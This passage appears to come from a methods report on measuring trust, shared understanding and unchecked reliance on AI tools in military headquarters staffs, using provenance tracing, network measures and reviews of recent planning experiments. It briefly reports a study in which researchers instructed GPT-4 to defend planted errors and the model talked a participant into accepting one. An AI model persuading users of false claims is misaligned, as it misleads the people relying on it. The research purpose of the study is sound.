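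A headquarters could use the same design for AI-assisted work. The evaluator would ask the S2 officer how thoroughly she checks a bot's summaries before sending them, and ask the plans officer how thoroughly he thinks she checks them. If she says she corrects only the grammar, but he believes she compares every claim with the original reports, there is a serious misunderstanding between them.

The answers are still opinions, and Ali and colleagues had no independent record of events to compare them with. Respondents also found the survey's fine distinctions difficult. Interviews worked better, but those with senior officers took up to 90 minutes. The averaging can also mislead, because it includes only the people who named a link. If one of four officers on a shift values a product highly and the other three never mention it, the link gets the same weight as if all four valued it highly.

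### The Army's 256 measures

The Army tried to measure headquarters comprehensively long before staffs had AI tools. *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX* (Castro, Collingwood and colleagues, 1992) reports a trial of the Army Command and Control Evaluation System at a five-day exercise in 1991. The system used 256 measures to score how a staff handled information, made plans and issued orders. Fourteen observers collected the data, but only two had used the system before, and none were allowed to interrupt the staff with questions.

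The researchers could not compute many of the measures. For example, measuring whether different command posts had the same picture of the battlefield required two assessments of the same subject at about the same time, and the observers had recorded no such pair. Missing data also affected some of the scores the researchers did compute. Coordination within command posts succeeded in 63 of 66 cases (95 percent), but this left out 15 cases whose outcome nobody saw. If all 15 had failed, the rate would have been 78 percent.

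The observers counted how often staff queried reports with missing or unclear information, and this group of measures is still worth borrowing. The division's tactical command post, which ran the close battle, queried 14 of 21 such reports about friendly forces and all 7 about the enemy. A brigade headquarters queried 2 of 41 about friendly forces and 2 of 25 about the enemy. Castro and colleagues conclude that the brigade essentially ignored the problems in the enemy reports. However, its staff may have found the missing facts elsewhere or asked about them when no observer was near.

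### Adding an AI tool to each method

None of these methods would register a language model without changes.

| Method | What it records | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone logs | Sender, receiver and time | The tool's log of users and outputs, and a mark on messages that contain its text |
| Wearable badges | Who faces whom, and when | The times at which people used the tool, to show whom they met next |
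| EAST | Tasks, communication and information needs | Prompting and checking as tasks, the tool as a node, and a mark on information it produced |
| Situation awareness weighted network | The awareness people say they give and receive | The tool as a node, and questions about which products contain its output and who checked them |
| 1991 evaluation system | Observers' scores for staff work | Separate query rates for reports from people and from machines |

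Each bot should have its own node, labelled with its version. If an evaluator uses one node for "the AI" and draws prompts as links from officers to it, the map would contain a route from the S2 officer through the AI to the S4 officer, even if their two bots share no data.

### Whether a link means trust

A strong link can come from distrust as well as trust. In another invented case, the S4 officer sends the S2 officer 15 messages a day because he doubts the bot's vehicle counts and wants each one confirmed. The plans officer receives one summary from the S2 officer each morning and copies it into the plan. On the map, the S2 officer has a much stronger link with the S4 officer, even though he trusts her work less than the plans officer does.

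Links also follow the organisation of the staff. Officers in the email study wrote mostly within their own cells, which could reflect their duties as easily as their confidence in each other. Some reliance also leaves no link between people. Walker and colleagues give the example of an enemy force whose position changes on a shared map display. Everyone who looks at the map learns of the change without anyone sending a message.

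To test whether links indicate trust within a particular headquarters, an evaluator can add officers' trust ratings of one another to an exponential random graph model that already includes section, rank and replies. If the ratings do not help to predict who writes to whom, the evaluator should not use links as a substitute for them. The ratings must include some pairs who rarely communicate, because if officers rate only the colleagues whose work they use, the data will contain almost no pairs without links for comparison. Even if the ratings do help, the reason might be that contact builds trust, so the evaluator should collect them before the period the map covers.

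Leaving out unrecorded conversations can distort the map. In the first invented network, 90 percent of the 20 machine-derived claims reached the commander through the plans officer. If the S2 officer also tells the commander ten more at an evening meeting that no system records, the commander receives 30 claims and the plans officer's share falls to 60 percent. The missing conversations are also unlikely to be random, because officers may prefer to voice doubts about a colleague or a bot in person.

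An observer could sit with the commander for a few randomly chosen hours on each shift, note every machine-derived claim that arrives, and compare the notes with the logs. This would give a rough estimate of how much the map leaves out, though an observer, like a recorder, may make people guarded. Finding out which of those claims the commander used requires following each one through the staff.

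## Tracing which staff member relied on which machine output

A wrong figure in a signed order looks the same whether an officer miscalculated it or a tool produced it and three people passed it on. To connect a person's decision to a specific AI output, an evaluator has to trace individual statements through every version of the staff's documents and then ask the people involved what they did.

### The procedure

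The work has seven steps:

1. Save every version of the product, from the first draft to the signed copy.
2. Divide the product into checkable claims and number them.
3. Give every AI output an identifier, and store it with the prompt, the tool's version, the time and the name of the person who wrote the prompt.
4. Link each machine-derived claim to the output it came from.
5. Link each edit, check and approval to a named person and a time.
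6. Establish which claims were right, using sources other than the staff's AI tools.
7. Interview the people who handled the claims, within a day if possible.

The evaluator has to set up the recording before the exercise, because nobody can recover an overwritten draft or an unsaved prompt. A brigade may want the same records for its own use. The captains at Fort Polk argue in their Modern War Institute article that a brigade without version control, named validators and one authoritative copy of each product is worse off with AI than without it.

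A claim is the smallest statement that could be wrong by itself. "The battalion departs at 0345 on Route Blue and arrives at 0600" contains three claims: the departure time, the route and the arrival time. An instruction such as "seize Hill 210" is neither true nor false, but it may name the wrong hill. Two people should independently divide the same page into claims and compare results.

Some claims have both a human and a machine source. At Fort Polk, an AI tool drafted an order from a transcript of what the planners said. The claims in that draft are machine-derived because they reached the order through an AI output, but the evaluator should also link them to the transcript. If the order reverses two phase lines, the transcript may show whether a planner misspoke or the tool changed the meaning.

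### The W3C PROV model

An evaluator can record these links in an existing format, PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)'s general standard for provenance. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents and data, dates PROV's publication to 30 April 2013 and lists audit trails among its uses. PROV's vocabulary is deliberately not tied to any one field, so a headquarters can add its own terms.

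In W3C's *PROV-DM*, the document that sets out the data model, provenance is information about how something came to exist, which people can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. The model has three basic classes:

- An entity is a thing, such as a prompt, an AI response or an order.
- An activity is something that happens over time, such as a call to a language model, an edit or an approval.
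- An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, which can be a captain, a staff section or a program.

Named relations connect them.

| Relation | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | Activity to entity | Logistics review → movement table |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity to activity | AI response → model call |
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to entity | Order → movement table |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity to agent | Logistics review → logistics officer |
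| wasAttributedTo | Entity to agent | Movement table → planner |
| wasInformedBy | Activity to activity | Table entry → model call |

Each arrow points from a result to its source, so an evaluator can start with the published order and follow the arrows back to a prompt.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to language models by adding separate entries for the prompt, the model and its settings, the call and the response. The team tried it on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent decides how to print each layer and one bad decision can spoil later ones. The linked record lets a user ask which data led to a decision, which later results it affected and where an error began. Those questions are equally useful in a headquarters. However, the trial was preliminary, and software carried out most of the workflow,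 whereas staff officers also read figures aloud and copy them by hand.

### One wrong march time

In this invented case, a battalion has to arrive by 0600 after a 60-kilometre drive. It can drive 45 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, but the other 15 are steep and allow only 12 kilometres an hour. The march therefore takes

45 / 30 + 15 / 12 = 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75 hours,

or 2 hours 45 minutes. Captain Reed, a planner, gives an AI tool the distance but not the slope. The tool assumes 30 kilometres an hour throughout and returns 2 hours, which is 45 minutes too short. The captains at Fort Polk reported errors of similar size.

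| Time | Activity | Person responsible | Used | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0910 | Model call | Captain Reed, planner | Prompt P17 | AI response R17: 2 h |
| 0920 | Table entry | Captain Reed | R17 | Movement table, version 1: 2 h |
| 0950 | Logistics review | Captain Ortiz, logistics | Version 1, fuel plan | Version 2: 2 h 15 min, including a 15-minute fuel halt |
| 1030 | Order drafting | Major Shah, operations | Version 2, required arrival time | Draft order: depart 0345 |
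| 1100 | Approval | Colonel Lane, commander | Draft order | Signed order: depart 0345 |

With the fuel halt, the march really takes 3 hours, so the battalion should leave at 0300. If it leaves at 0345, it will arrive at 0645.

"Depart 0345" appears nowhere in the tool's output, so a search for the tool's words would not find it. The derivation links trace it from the signed order, through the draft and both versions of the table, to R17. The stored prompt shows that Reed never mentioned the slope, so a better prompt might have prevented the error.

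The evaluator can also follow the links forward from R17. If the artillery timetable used version 1 of the movement table, correcting only the order would leave the timetable wrong, and the guns might fire at the wrong moment. The captains describe how every refinement of a plan forces changes to timelines, tasks and matrices, so one outdated figure can easily remain in several products.

If Ortiz had opened a road map during his review, the PROV record would show that the review used the map, but not that the map contradicted the 2-hour figure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what AI agents do, lists support and contradiction among the relations that PROV does not directly express, because they depend on comparing the content of the evidence with the claim. A headquarters should therefore add an entry for each check, giving the claim, the evidence, the person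 who checked it and the result.

### Exposure, adoption, checking and reliance

The evaluator needs separate evidence for whether each officer saw the march time, adopted it, checked it and relied on it, because even a complete set of links does not show what the officer did with it.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The person saw or heard the claim | A log showing that the page was open, or a record of the briefing, supported by an interview | The person's name on a distribution list |
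| Adoption | The person used the claim in their own work or decision | Version history, or a decision that depends on the claim | The person's view happens to match the AI's |
| Checking | The person compared the claim with evidence independent of the AI output | A recalculation or source comparison that the person can reproduce | Initials, or a follow-up question to the same tool |
| Reliance | The person adopted the claim without independently establishing that it was right | Evidence of adoption, and a search for checks that found none | A high trust rating |

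*Collaborative Data Collection during Strong Angel and RIMPAC 2000* (2000), a study by the US research organisation MITRE, describes how military staff and aid workers used an electronic logbook called CommandNet during a multinational naval exercise. The server recorded the text and time of every entry, its author's identity or role, and moves from one screen to another. It could not record scrolling or the opening and closing of browser windows, so the researchers did not know exactly what a user was looking at. Modern software can log scrolling, but this does not establish whether an officer read the text on the screen.

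Agreement with an AI does not by itself show that a person adopted its output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the person may already have held the same view. Recording a person's first answer before they see the AI's, as the West Point experiment did, addresses this when the answer is a label or a number. People working with a language model often have no separate first answer, because they prompt, edit and prompt again. They may also accept one part of an output and reject another. An evaluator can measure this partial use by dividing the product into claims and recording, for example, that an officer took the route from a draft but replaced its timings.

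A check may also cover only part of a figure. In the march-time case, Ortiz added the fuel halt correctly, but a reader might take his initials to mean that he had verified the whole figure.

| Person | Saw the figure in | Used it in | Checked the march time | Knew that a tool produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | AI response | Movement table, version 1 | No | Yes |
| Ortiz | Movement table, version 1 | Movement table, version 2 | No, only the fuel halt | No |
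| Shah | Movement table, version 2 | Draft order | No | No |
| Lane | Draft order | Signed order | No | No |

All four relied on the tool, and Ortiz, Shah and Lane did so second-hand and without knowing it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance in open-ended work by its outcome, such as whether the user achieved the goal. For facts that people can verify, they accept judging it by whether the claim is correct. Correctness is a better standard for a march time, because an attack can fail despite a correct timetable, or succeed despite a wrong one because the enemy was also late.

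### Interviewing people about their own work

The last columns of the table depend on interviews. The evaluator should show an officer the version they worked on and ask how they arrived at the figure, what they looked at and where they thought the figure came from. The evaluator should ask these questions before mentioning AI, because once Shah learns that a tool produced the march time, he may sincerely remember doubting it, even if he did not at the time.

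If the evaluator asks only about wrong claims, officers will soon learn that a question about a claim means it was wrong. The interviews should therefore cover all the wrong claims and a random sample of the right ones, without revealing which are which. If an officer says they checked a claim, the evaluator can ask them to repeat the check. Ortiz, for example, might say he checked the march time but then demonstrate only how he added the fuel halt.

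Evaluators can check logs and interviews against each other. MITRE's researchers used server records to test what people said about the logbook, and an observer's notes to explain unusual activity in the records. But they surveyed only 24 of about 110 users because of tight schedules. In a headquarters, the staff with the least time to answer questions may also have had the least time to check the machine's output, so the evaluator should book short interviews with key staff in advance.

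### Finding machine text in an order

When the links between outputs and products are incomplete, a program can look for AI text in the order. Text matching compares each claim with the stored outputs and flags close matches. One measure that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for comparing drafts is normalised edit distance, which can be calculated as

distance = fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other / length of the longer text

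Changing "Depart at 0345" to "Depart at 0300" alters only 2 of 14 characters, a distance of 0.14, but makes the departure 45 minutes earlier. "Two hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing and share few characters. Measures of semantic similarity, which compare meaning, are better at finding paraphrases. They can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only in whether the enemy is north or south of a river.

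Suppose an invented order contains 60 claims, of which 24 are machine-derived. A matching program flags 30 claims, 22 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are

precision = 22 / 30 = 73 percent

recall = 22 / 24 = 92 percent

An evaluator who accepted every flag would report that half the order came from AI, when the true share is 40 percent. If the program has the same precision and recall on similar orders, the evaluator can correct the total by multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by recall. The corrected total does not show which 8 flags are wrong or which 2 claims the program missed, one of which might be the 0345 departure.

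False matches are common where everyone writes in the same format. Many CommandNet users learned to write entries by copying the style of existing ones, and Army staffs share doctrine and templates. A claim may also match because the staff gave the division's order to the AI tool, which repeated the claim in its summary. The officer's claim is machine-derived only if it was copied from the summary rather than the order. The wording is identical either way, so the evaluator has to check the version history or ask the officer.

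### An order of 60 claims

Once the evaluator has traced all 60 claims and corrected the matching errors, the results for the invented order are as follows.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-derived claims | 24 of 60 | 40 percent |
| Machine-derived claims that somebody checked | 15 of 24 | 62.5 percent |
| Machine-derived claims that somebody passed on unchecked, unaware of their origin | 6 of 24 | 25 percent |
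| Wrong machine-derived claims that the staff published | 1 of 4 | 25 percent |

Checkers found and corrected 3 of the 4 wrong claims. The fourth was among the 9 claims that nobody checked. For 6 of those 9, at least one person who passed the claim on did not know it came from AI, so a visible label might have prompted a check. For the other 3, everyone who passed the claim on knew, so a label would have added no information. The interviews should try to find out why these people did not check. They may have been short of time or may have trusted the tool.

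The two results of 25 percent have different denominators and different precision. With only 4 wrong claims, the staff's underlying rate of publishing errors could plausibly be from about 5 to 70 percent. Claims from one output can also be wrong for the same reason, which makes the estimate less certain.

The evaluator should also trace the 36 claims written by people. If the staff published 18 of them (50 percent) unchecked, compared with 37.5 percent of the machine-derived claims, they were more careful with the tool's claims than with one another's. A report on the AI claims alone would give the opposite impression.

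### A criterion for the whole headquarters

When one officer relies on a claim without checking it, someone else on the staff may already have checked it. If Ortiz had recalculated the march time from the road data, Shah could have used it without repeating the work. Shah would still have relied on what he received, but the headquarters would have verified it. Requiring every officer to check every claim would use up the time that dividing work among a staff is meant to save.

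A headquarters-level measure should therefore count a machine-derived claim as relied on when the staff published it and nobody had verified it:

headquarters reliance rate = machine-derived claims published without verification / all machine-derived claims published

In the invented order, the rate is 9 / 24 = 37.5 percent. A claim counts as verified if someone has finished checking it against independent evidence. Corrected claims stay in the total and count as verified.

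| Case | Does it count as headquarters reliance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz recalculates the march time, and Shah and Lane use his result | No | One person verified it |
| Four officers initial the order without checking the figure | Yes | Their initials are not evidence of a check |
| Two officers compare the figure with the same AI summary | Yes | The summary is not independent evidence |
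| Ortiz verifies the figure, and the tool then changes it | Yes | His check covered a different figure |
| Lane publishes the figure marked "unconfirmed" because time has run out | Yes | Nobody verified it, although Lane accepted the risk knowingly |
| Ortiz checks the figure against an outdated map and wrongly confirms it | No | He completed a check, but it failed |

The last case shows that the criterion is not enough by itself, because a staff could reach a rate of 0 percent with bad checks. The evaluator therefore also has to report how many wrong claims the staff published. The "unconfirmed" case should have its own line in the report, because accepting a known risk under pressure is different from not knowing about it.

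The criterion also needs an empirical test of whether unverified claims turn out to be wrong more often after publication than verified ones, as they should if it is useful. In the invented order, 1 of the 9 unverified claims was wrong and none of the 15 verified ones was, which is far too little evidence. If the true error rates were 11 and 2 percent, an evaluator would need roughly 115 claims of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 13 such orders, or more if errors cluster within an order, while the brigade at Fort Polk produced three in its whole rotation.

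Officers tend to check claims that look suspicious, so comparing the original error rates of checked and unchecked claims would be misleading. In the example, 3 of the 15 checked claims were originally wrong (20 percent), compared with 1 of the 9 unchecked claims (11 percent), which could wrongly suggest that checking causes errors.

Missing records also make the rate uncertain. If the evaluator cannot establish whether anyone checked 2 of the 9 claims, the evaluator should report a range from 7/24 to 9/24, or 29 to 37.5 percent. Counting every claim without a recorded check as unchecked would penalise officers who verify a claim in person without recording it.

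### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Tracing every claim is slow, so it would help to know which to check first. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use their computers. They had 77 people from two universities use GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the model's answers and instructed it to defend them if challenged.

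A browser extension recorded actions such as clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's accuracy with and without the model. A program then divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar sequences of actions. Eighteen of the groups had clearly high or low overreliance, and the researchers used them to describe five patterns.

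| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Starting the task | No distinct pattern | Careful reading of the task |
| Consulting the model | Returning to its answer for each decision | Reading its answer, then making several decisions alone |
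| Editing | Quick scrolling and large blocks of pasted text | Small changes in particular places |
| Hesitating | A pause and further questions to the model, followed by acceptance | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern matters most for a headquarters. One participant disagreed with the model, discussed the disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". A log of that exchange would look like careful questioning, so a follow-up question to the same tool should not count as a check.

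The link between copying and overreliance is partly built into the measure. Someone who pastes more text with planted errors will usually end up with more errors, however carefully they read it. The study assigned each participant's score for the whole task to every time window, so it cannot show that someone was overrelying during a particular window. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour. They consider their data insufficient for a predictive model and note that the tasks had low stakes. Some participant counts differ between their summary table and their text.

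These patterns could help an evaluator decide where to start tracing, but they should not be used to score individual officers. Someone who pastes six paragraphs in a minute may have read them all beforehand, or may be assembling text that colleagues have already checked. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also tracking whether people open sources. This is useful evidence, but an officer can open a source without comparing it with the claim.

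### Where the record breaks

Speech leaves the largest gap in the record. If Reed reads "two hours" aloud from his screen and Ortiz types it into the table, no file links the entry to what was on the screen. An observer at the main briefings can write down each figure, who gave it and any source they mentioned. Interviews can fill in some of the rest, but the evaluator should mark links based on memory as less certain than those based on logs.

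When several people on the night shift share one login, such as "S4 night", the logs don't show which of them took an action. Even in CommandNet's logs, authors were sometimes listed only by role. Individual logins solve this problem where security rules and equipment allow them. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a duty roster to narrow the possibilities, and should attribute the action to the shift instead of guessing at a name.

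AI features built into ordinary software may leave no prompt to trace. An email program can suggest a sentence, and a translation feature can change a unit's name. Before the exercise, the evaluator should list these features and either log their use or switch them off. Claims of unknown origin belong in a separate category, because counting them as human would understate the AI's share.

Asking officers to label AI text by hand is unlikely to close these gaps. Very few CommandNet users marked entries with a category or importance level, although the software let them. Automatic labels are better, but server records also need cleaning. CommandNet sometimes froze after a user submitted an entry, and people who clicked again created duplicates. If an evaluator counted each duplicate, one AI claim could appear to have several independent authors.

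### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent can choose its own sources, use other software and give tasks to other agents before an officer sees anything, so saving only the first prompt and the final answer would miss most of that work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It argues that evaluators should examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, because an acceptable final answer can hide a bad step.

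In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a shared picture of the sea across changes of watch. It stores its own inferences alongside sensor observations without marking which are which, so the incoming officer may mistake an inference for an observation. To prevent this, the system has to attach a source to each item when it creates the item. Richard and colleagues report that few systems do this.

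A trace of an agent's steps shows which items it used, but not which of them changed the result. To find out, an evaluator can replay the task, changing only one item. Suppose the agent recommends a late departure in 18 of 20 runs when its memory contains an outdated road report, and in 3 of 20 runs without the report. The report very probably influenced the recommendation. This finding applies to the configuration the evaluator replayed, which may differ from the one in use a week later.

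Richard and colleagues also recommend planting faults where one agent hands work to another. In an exercise, an evaluator could change a correct march time of 2 hours 45 minutes to 2 hours and record the last agent, officer and product to contain the error. An automatic format check would not catch this error because "2 hours" is a valid duration. They warn in their review that an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. A commander may then read the wrong figure in three summaries that all come from the same mistake.

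Their recommendations come from documents and interviews, and they tested no system. They also did not assess methods for judging human supervision, because those methods depend on studies of people, which their collection did not include. Evaluators should therefore let planted faults pass from the last agent to the staff, to see whether an officer stops any faults the software did not stop.

### Approval without reading, and the effect of being watched

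An approval record shows who accepted responsibility for an order, but not whether that person read it. Suppose a commander opens a 5,000-word order and approves it 90 seconds later. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 20 minutes. The commander may have approved it without reading it, or may have read a paper copy or attended the briefing where the staff went through it. The evaluator needs to ask which happened before treating the approval as evidence that the commander saw every claim in the order.

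Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues point out that they can rise because a system has become more reliable or because approval has become routine. Like any single score, an approval rate also doesn't show whether an officer rejected incorrect recommendations or correct ones, so the evaluator should record which recommendations officers reject and why.

Logging can change the behaviour it is meant to record. Officers who know that an evaluator will trace their work may check more claims than usual, which would make the 62.5 percent in the invented order higher than it would be in an ordinary week. Liu and colleagues did not ask participants to think aloud because, in pilot tests, people either stopped talking or found the task more demanding. Interrupting a staff officer after every edit would probably cause similar problems.

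Logging for a few days before the exercise gives officers time to get used to it. The evaluator can also compare how many corrections the headquarters issues after publication in logged and unlogged periods, since those records exist with or without logging. If the number of recorded prompts halves on the day logging starts while the staff produces orders as quickly as before, some officers may have moved to tools outside the log. They are more likely to admit this if the evaluator has promised, with the commander's agreement, that nobody will use the records to grade individuals.

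## Combining the measures in a headquarters study

Since 2025, the US armed forces have run a series of experiments in which military personnel plan with AI tools. The published results mostly cover the tools' speed and the quality of the plans. They include very little on whether a team trusts a tool, shares an understanding of it or passes on its errors.

### What recent experiments measured

The Air Force's series is the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, software teams quickly build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first sprint. Battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, and average decision time fell sevenfold. Because they always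 used the tools second, practice may explain part of the gain. The evidence that the tools raised anyone's confidence was anecdotal.

In the second sprint, AI tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general on the project said some of the AI plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained errors. Researchers also collected data on workload and "teaming dynamics", but the article gives no figures for either.

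The third sprint was the 2025 trial in which AI plans scored 97 percent for viability and human plans 48 percent. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the 97 percent is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 percent describes human performance in general. Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates quality. If six tools each had a true rate of 70 percent and each produced 20 plans, the best would score about 83 percent on average through luck alone.

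The conditions also favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the operators mostly knew air operations but had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. A comparison of machines with people also does not measure how well a staff would catch the machine's errors.

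Henley also writes that trust in AI rose steadily during the third sprint, but quotes only one operator in support, who said that outputs that were "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. Whether this increase was good depends on how she handled the part the AI didn't solve.

The latest sprint took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that showed operators and vendors measures of the decision process for each trial. This feedback helps developers but may also change operators' trust, so a trust study should record when each crew saw its results.

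The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth has published accounts of several experiments with its students. In one, in November 2025, two groups of 16 officers used an AI agent to judge the outcome of each turn in a wargame (Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*). They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* calls this a fivefold increase. But if nine is the total for both groups, as the wording in Small Wars Journal suggests, each completed only four or five.

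Every turn, the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words, which take three to five minutes to read, but the officers' validation meetings lasted 60 to 90 seconds. It is unclear whether the officers had read the whole text beforehand. The agent also reported a fuel shortfall that the sustainment planners had missed. An evaluator would have wanted to trace who checked that claim and what they changed.

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and students describe another wargame at the college, in which the staff thought an AI result was too favourable to their own side. The staff had the AI rerun the turn with weaker air and artillery support, and friendly strength fell from 75 to as low as 55 percent. The article concludes that this proved the AI's logic sound. The rerun shows only that the AI responded sensibly to its inputs, which an AI with the wrong casualty tables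 would also do. An independent check would have needed another source, such as an experienced human umpire.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a third experiment, which compared a staff of 14 students with two students who had built AI agents for mission analysis. The staff took about five hours and the pair took two. The AI briefing scored 60 percent for "equivalence" to the staff's briefing, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. Equivalence measures resemblance, so an AI briefing could score lower because it corrected a mistake the staff had made. With only one team on each side, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the ability of the two students.

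An older experiment shows a fairer way to grade staff products. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), nine Army and Marine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks. The researchers copied the staffs' handwritten planning tables into a spreadsheet to make them look more like the machine's, then randomly assigned the plans to the officers.

The Marine Corps study came closest to examining how teams use a tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a few students had access to a language model. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that students used it most in the early steps. Students who still used it in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suspect self-selection, which can raise the average rating even if nobody changes their mind.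 For example, if four students rate the tool 6 and six rate it 3, the average is 4.2. If the six then stop using it, the average among the remaining users is 6.

Students also used the tool more readily outside their own specialty, where they were probably least able to notice its mistakes. In the last and largest exercise, more of them worked in their own field and felt less need for it. Small groups often preferred to ask one another. Chapa and Cantu therefore recommend compulsory AI checkpoints, but these would make usage rates useless as a sign of trust.

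The Army's COA-GPT uses a language model to generate courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, first evaluated it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, measuring game score and casualties on each side. The "human feedback" was the same two instructions for every plan, so no staff had to decide whether to trust the tool. In July 2026, the Army took COA-GPT to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes experiments with soldiers but gives no results, and it leaves how AI changes staff responsibilities to future work.

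The table shows how far the published accounts cover the four subjects that matter for a team.

| Experiments | Team trust | Shared understanding | Communication | Traceable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH sprints | Remarks by individuals | No result | Data on "teaming dynamics", no figures | No result |
| Staff college | Remarks about individuals | No result | Meetings described, not analysed | Some corrections described, none counted |
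| Marine Corps teams | Ratings of answers, not of trust | No result | General observation that talk replaced the tool | Usage rates, but not what happened to the outputs |
| COA-GPT | No result | No result | No result | No result |

### A plan for one exercise

The following plan is invented. A brigade headquarters of 30 people works in two shifts for five days and publishes three orders. The commander wants to know how often unchecked AI errors could reach the battalions, and why.

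The main construct is therefore reliance by the whole headquarters, measured as the share of published machine-derived claims that nobody verified. The evaluator also counts how many wrong claims the staff published. Trust in the tools, trust in colleagues' work with them and knowledge of who checks what may explain the results. This question doesn't require a full trust matrix or wearable badges, though they might produce interesting data.

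The evaluator first needs to know how good the tools are. Richard and colleagues point out that users can match their reliance to a system only if there is a defined baseline for its performance. The evaluator could give each tool 100 problems that have known answers and resemble those in the exercise. An agent that keeps a memory can change from week to week without an announced update, so the evaluator should repeat some of the problems every day. Testing a copy of the agent keeps the questions out of the original's memory.

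| Measure | When | Who takes part | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in each named tool and in colleagues' work with it | Day before and last day | All 30 | 10 |
| Scenario questions, and who checks what | Day before and last day | All 30 | 16 |
| One question on trust, and one on whether anyone mentioned the tool | End of each shift | All 30 | 5 |
| Prompts, messages and document versions | Continuously | Software records them | 0 |
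| Interviews about traced claims | Within a day of each order | 8 people who handled the claims | 45 |
| Blind grading of the orders | After the exercise | Officers from outside the brigade | 0 |

Most of the staff each spend 31 minutes on the study over the five days, and the eight who are interviewed each spend 76. The total is 21.5 hours, or about 1.2 percent of the staff's time if everyone works 12 hours a day. The eight interviewees are probably among the busiest people in the headquarters. If the commander refuses them 76 minutes, the evaluator should drop the end-of-shift questions and the second knowledge test before cutting the interviews, because the main question depends on tracing. The evaluator needs more time than the staff combined, since tracing 180 claims, 60 from each of three orders, takes 30 hours at ten minutes a claim.

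Before anyone collects data, the evaluator and the commander should agree in writing on who will see it. Only the evaluator, who should be outside the chain of command, should hold records with names. The commander gets results for the headquarters as a whole and for groups of at least five. Suppliers get a list of their tools' errors without the users' names. The contract has to set this limit, because a supplier may already be able to see who uses its tool. The Marine college's vendor, for example, could see usage rates. If a wrong claim could endanger people outside the exercise, the evaluator should report it immediately without naming anyone who missed it.

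A minimum group size does not always keep individual ratings private. Suppose a section of six has an average trust rating of 4.0, one officer leaves, and the average becomes 4.6 with the other five ratings unchanged. The evaluator should not release both averages, because the ratings totalled 24 before and 23 afterwards, and anyone with both averages can work out that the departed officer gave a 1.

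### Why 300 respondents can be few cases

If an evaluator surveys 30 people in each of ten headquarters, the 300 answers are not independent. People in one headquarters share a commander, procedures and tools, and they hear the same stories about them. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of respondents in each headquarters, and ICC is the intraclass correlation ICC(1), the share of variation that lies between headquarters. If the ICC is 0.2,

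1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8

300 / 6.8 = 44

The 300 people therefore provide about as much information about average trust as 44 people who each come from a different headquarters. The margin of error is √6.8, or about 2.6, times as wide as it would be for 300 independent people.

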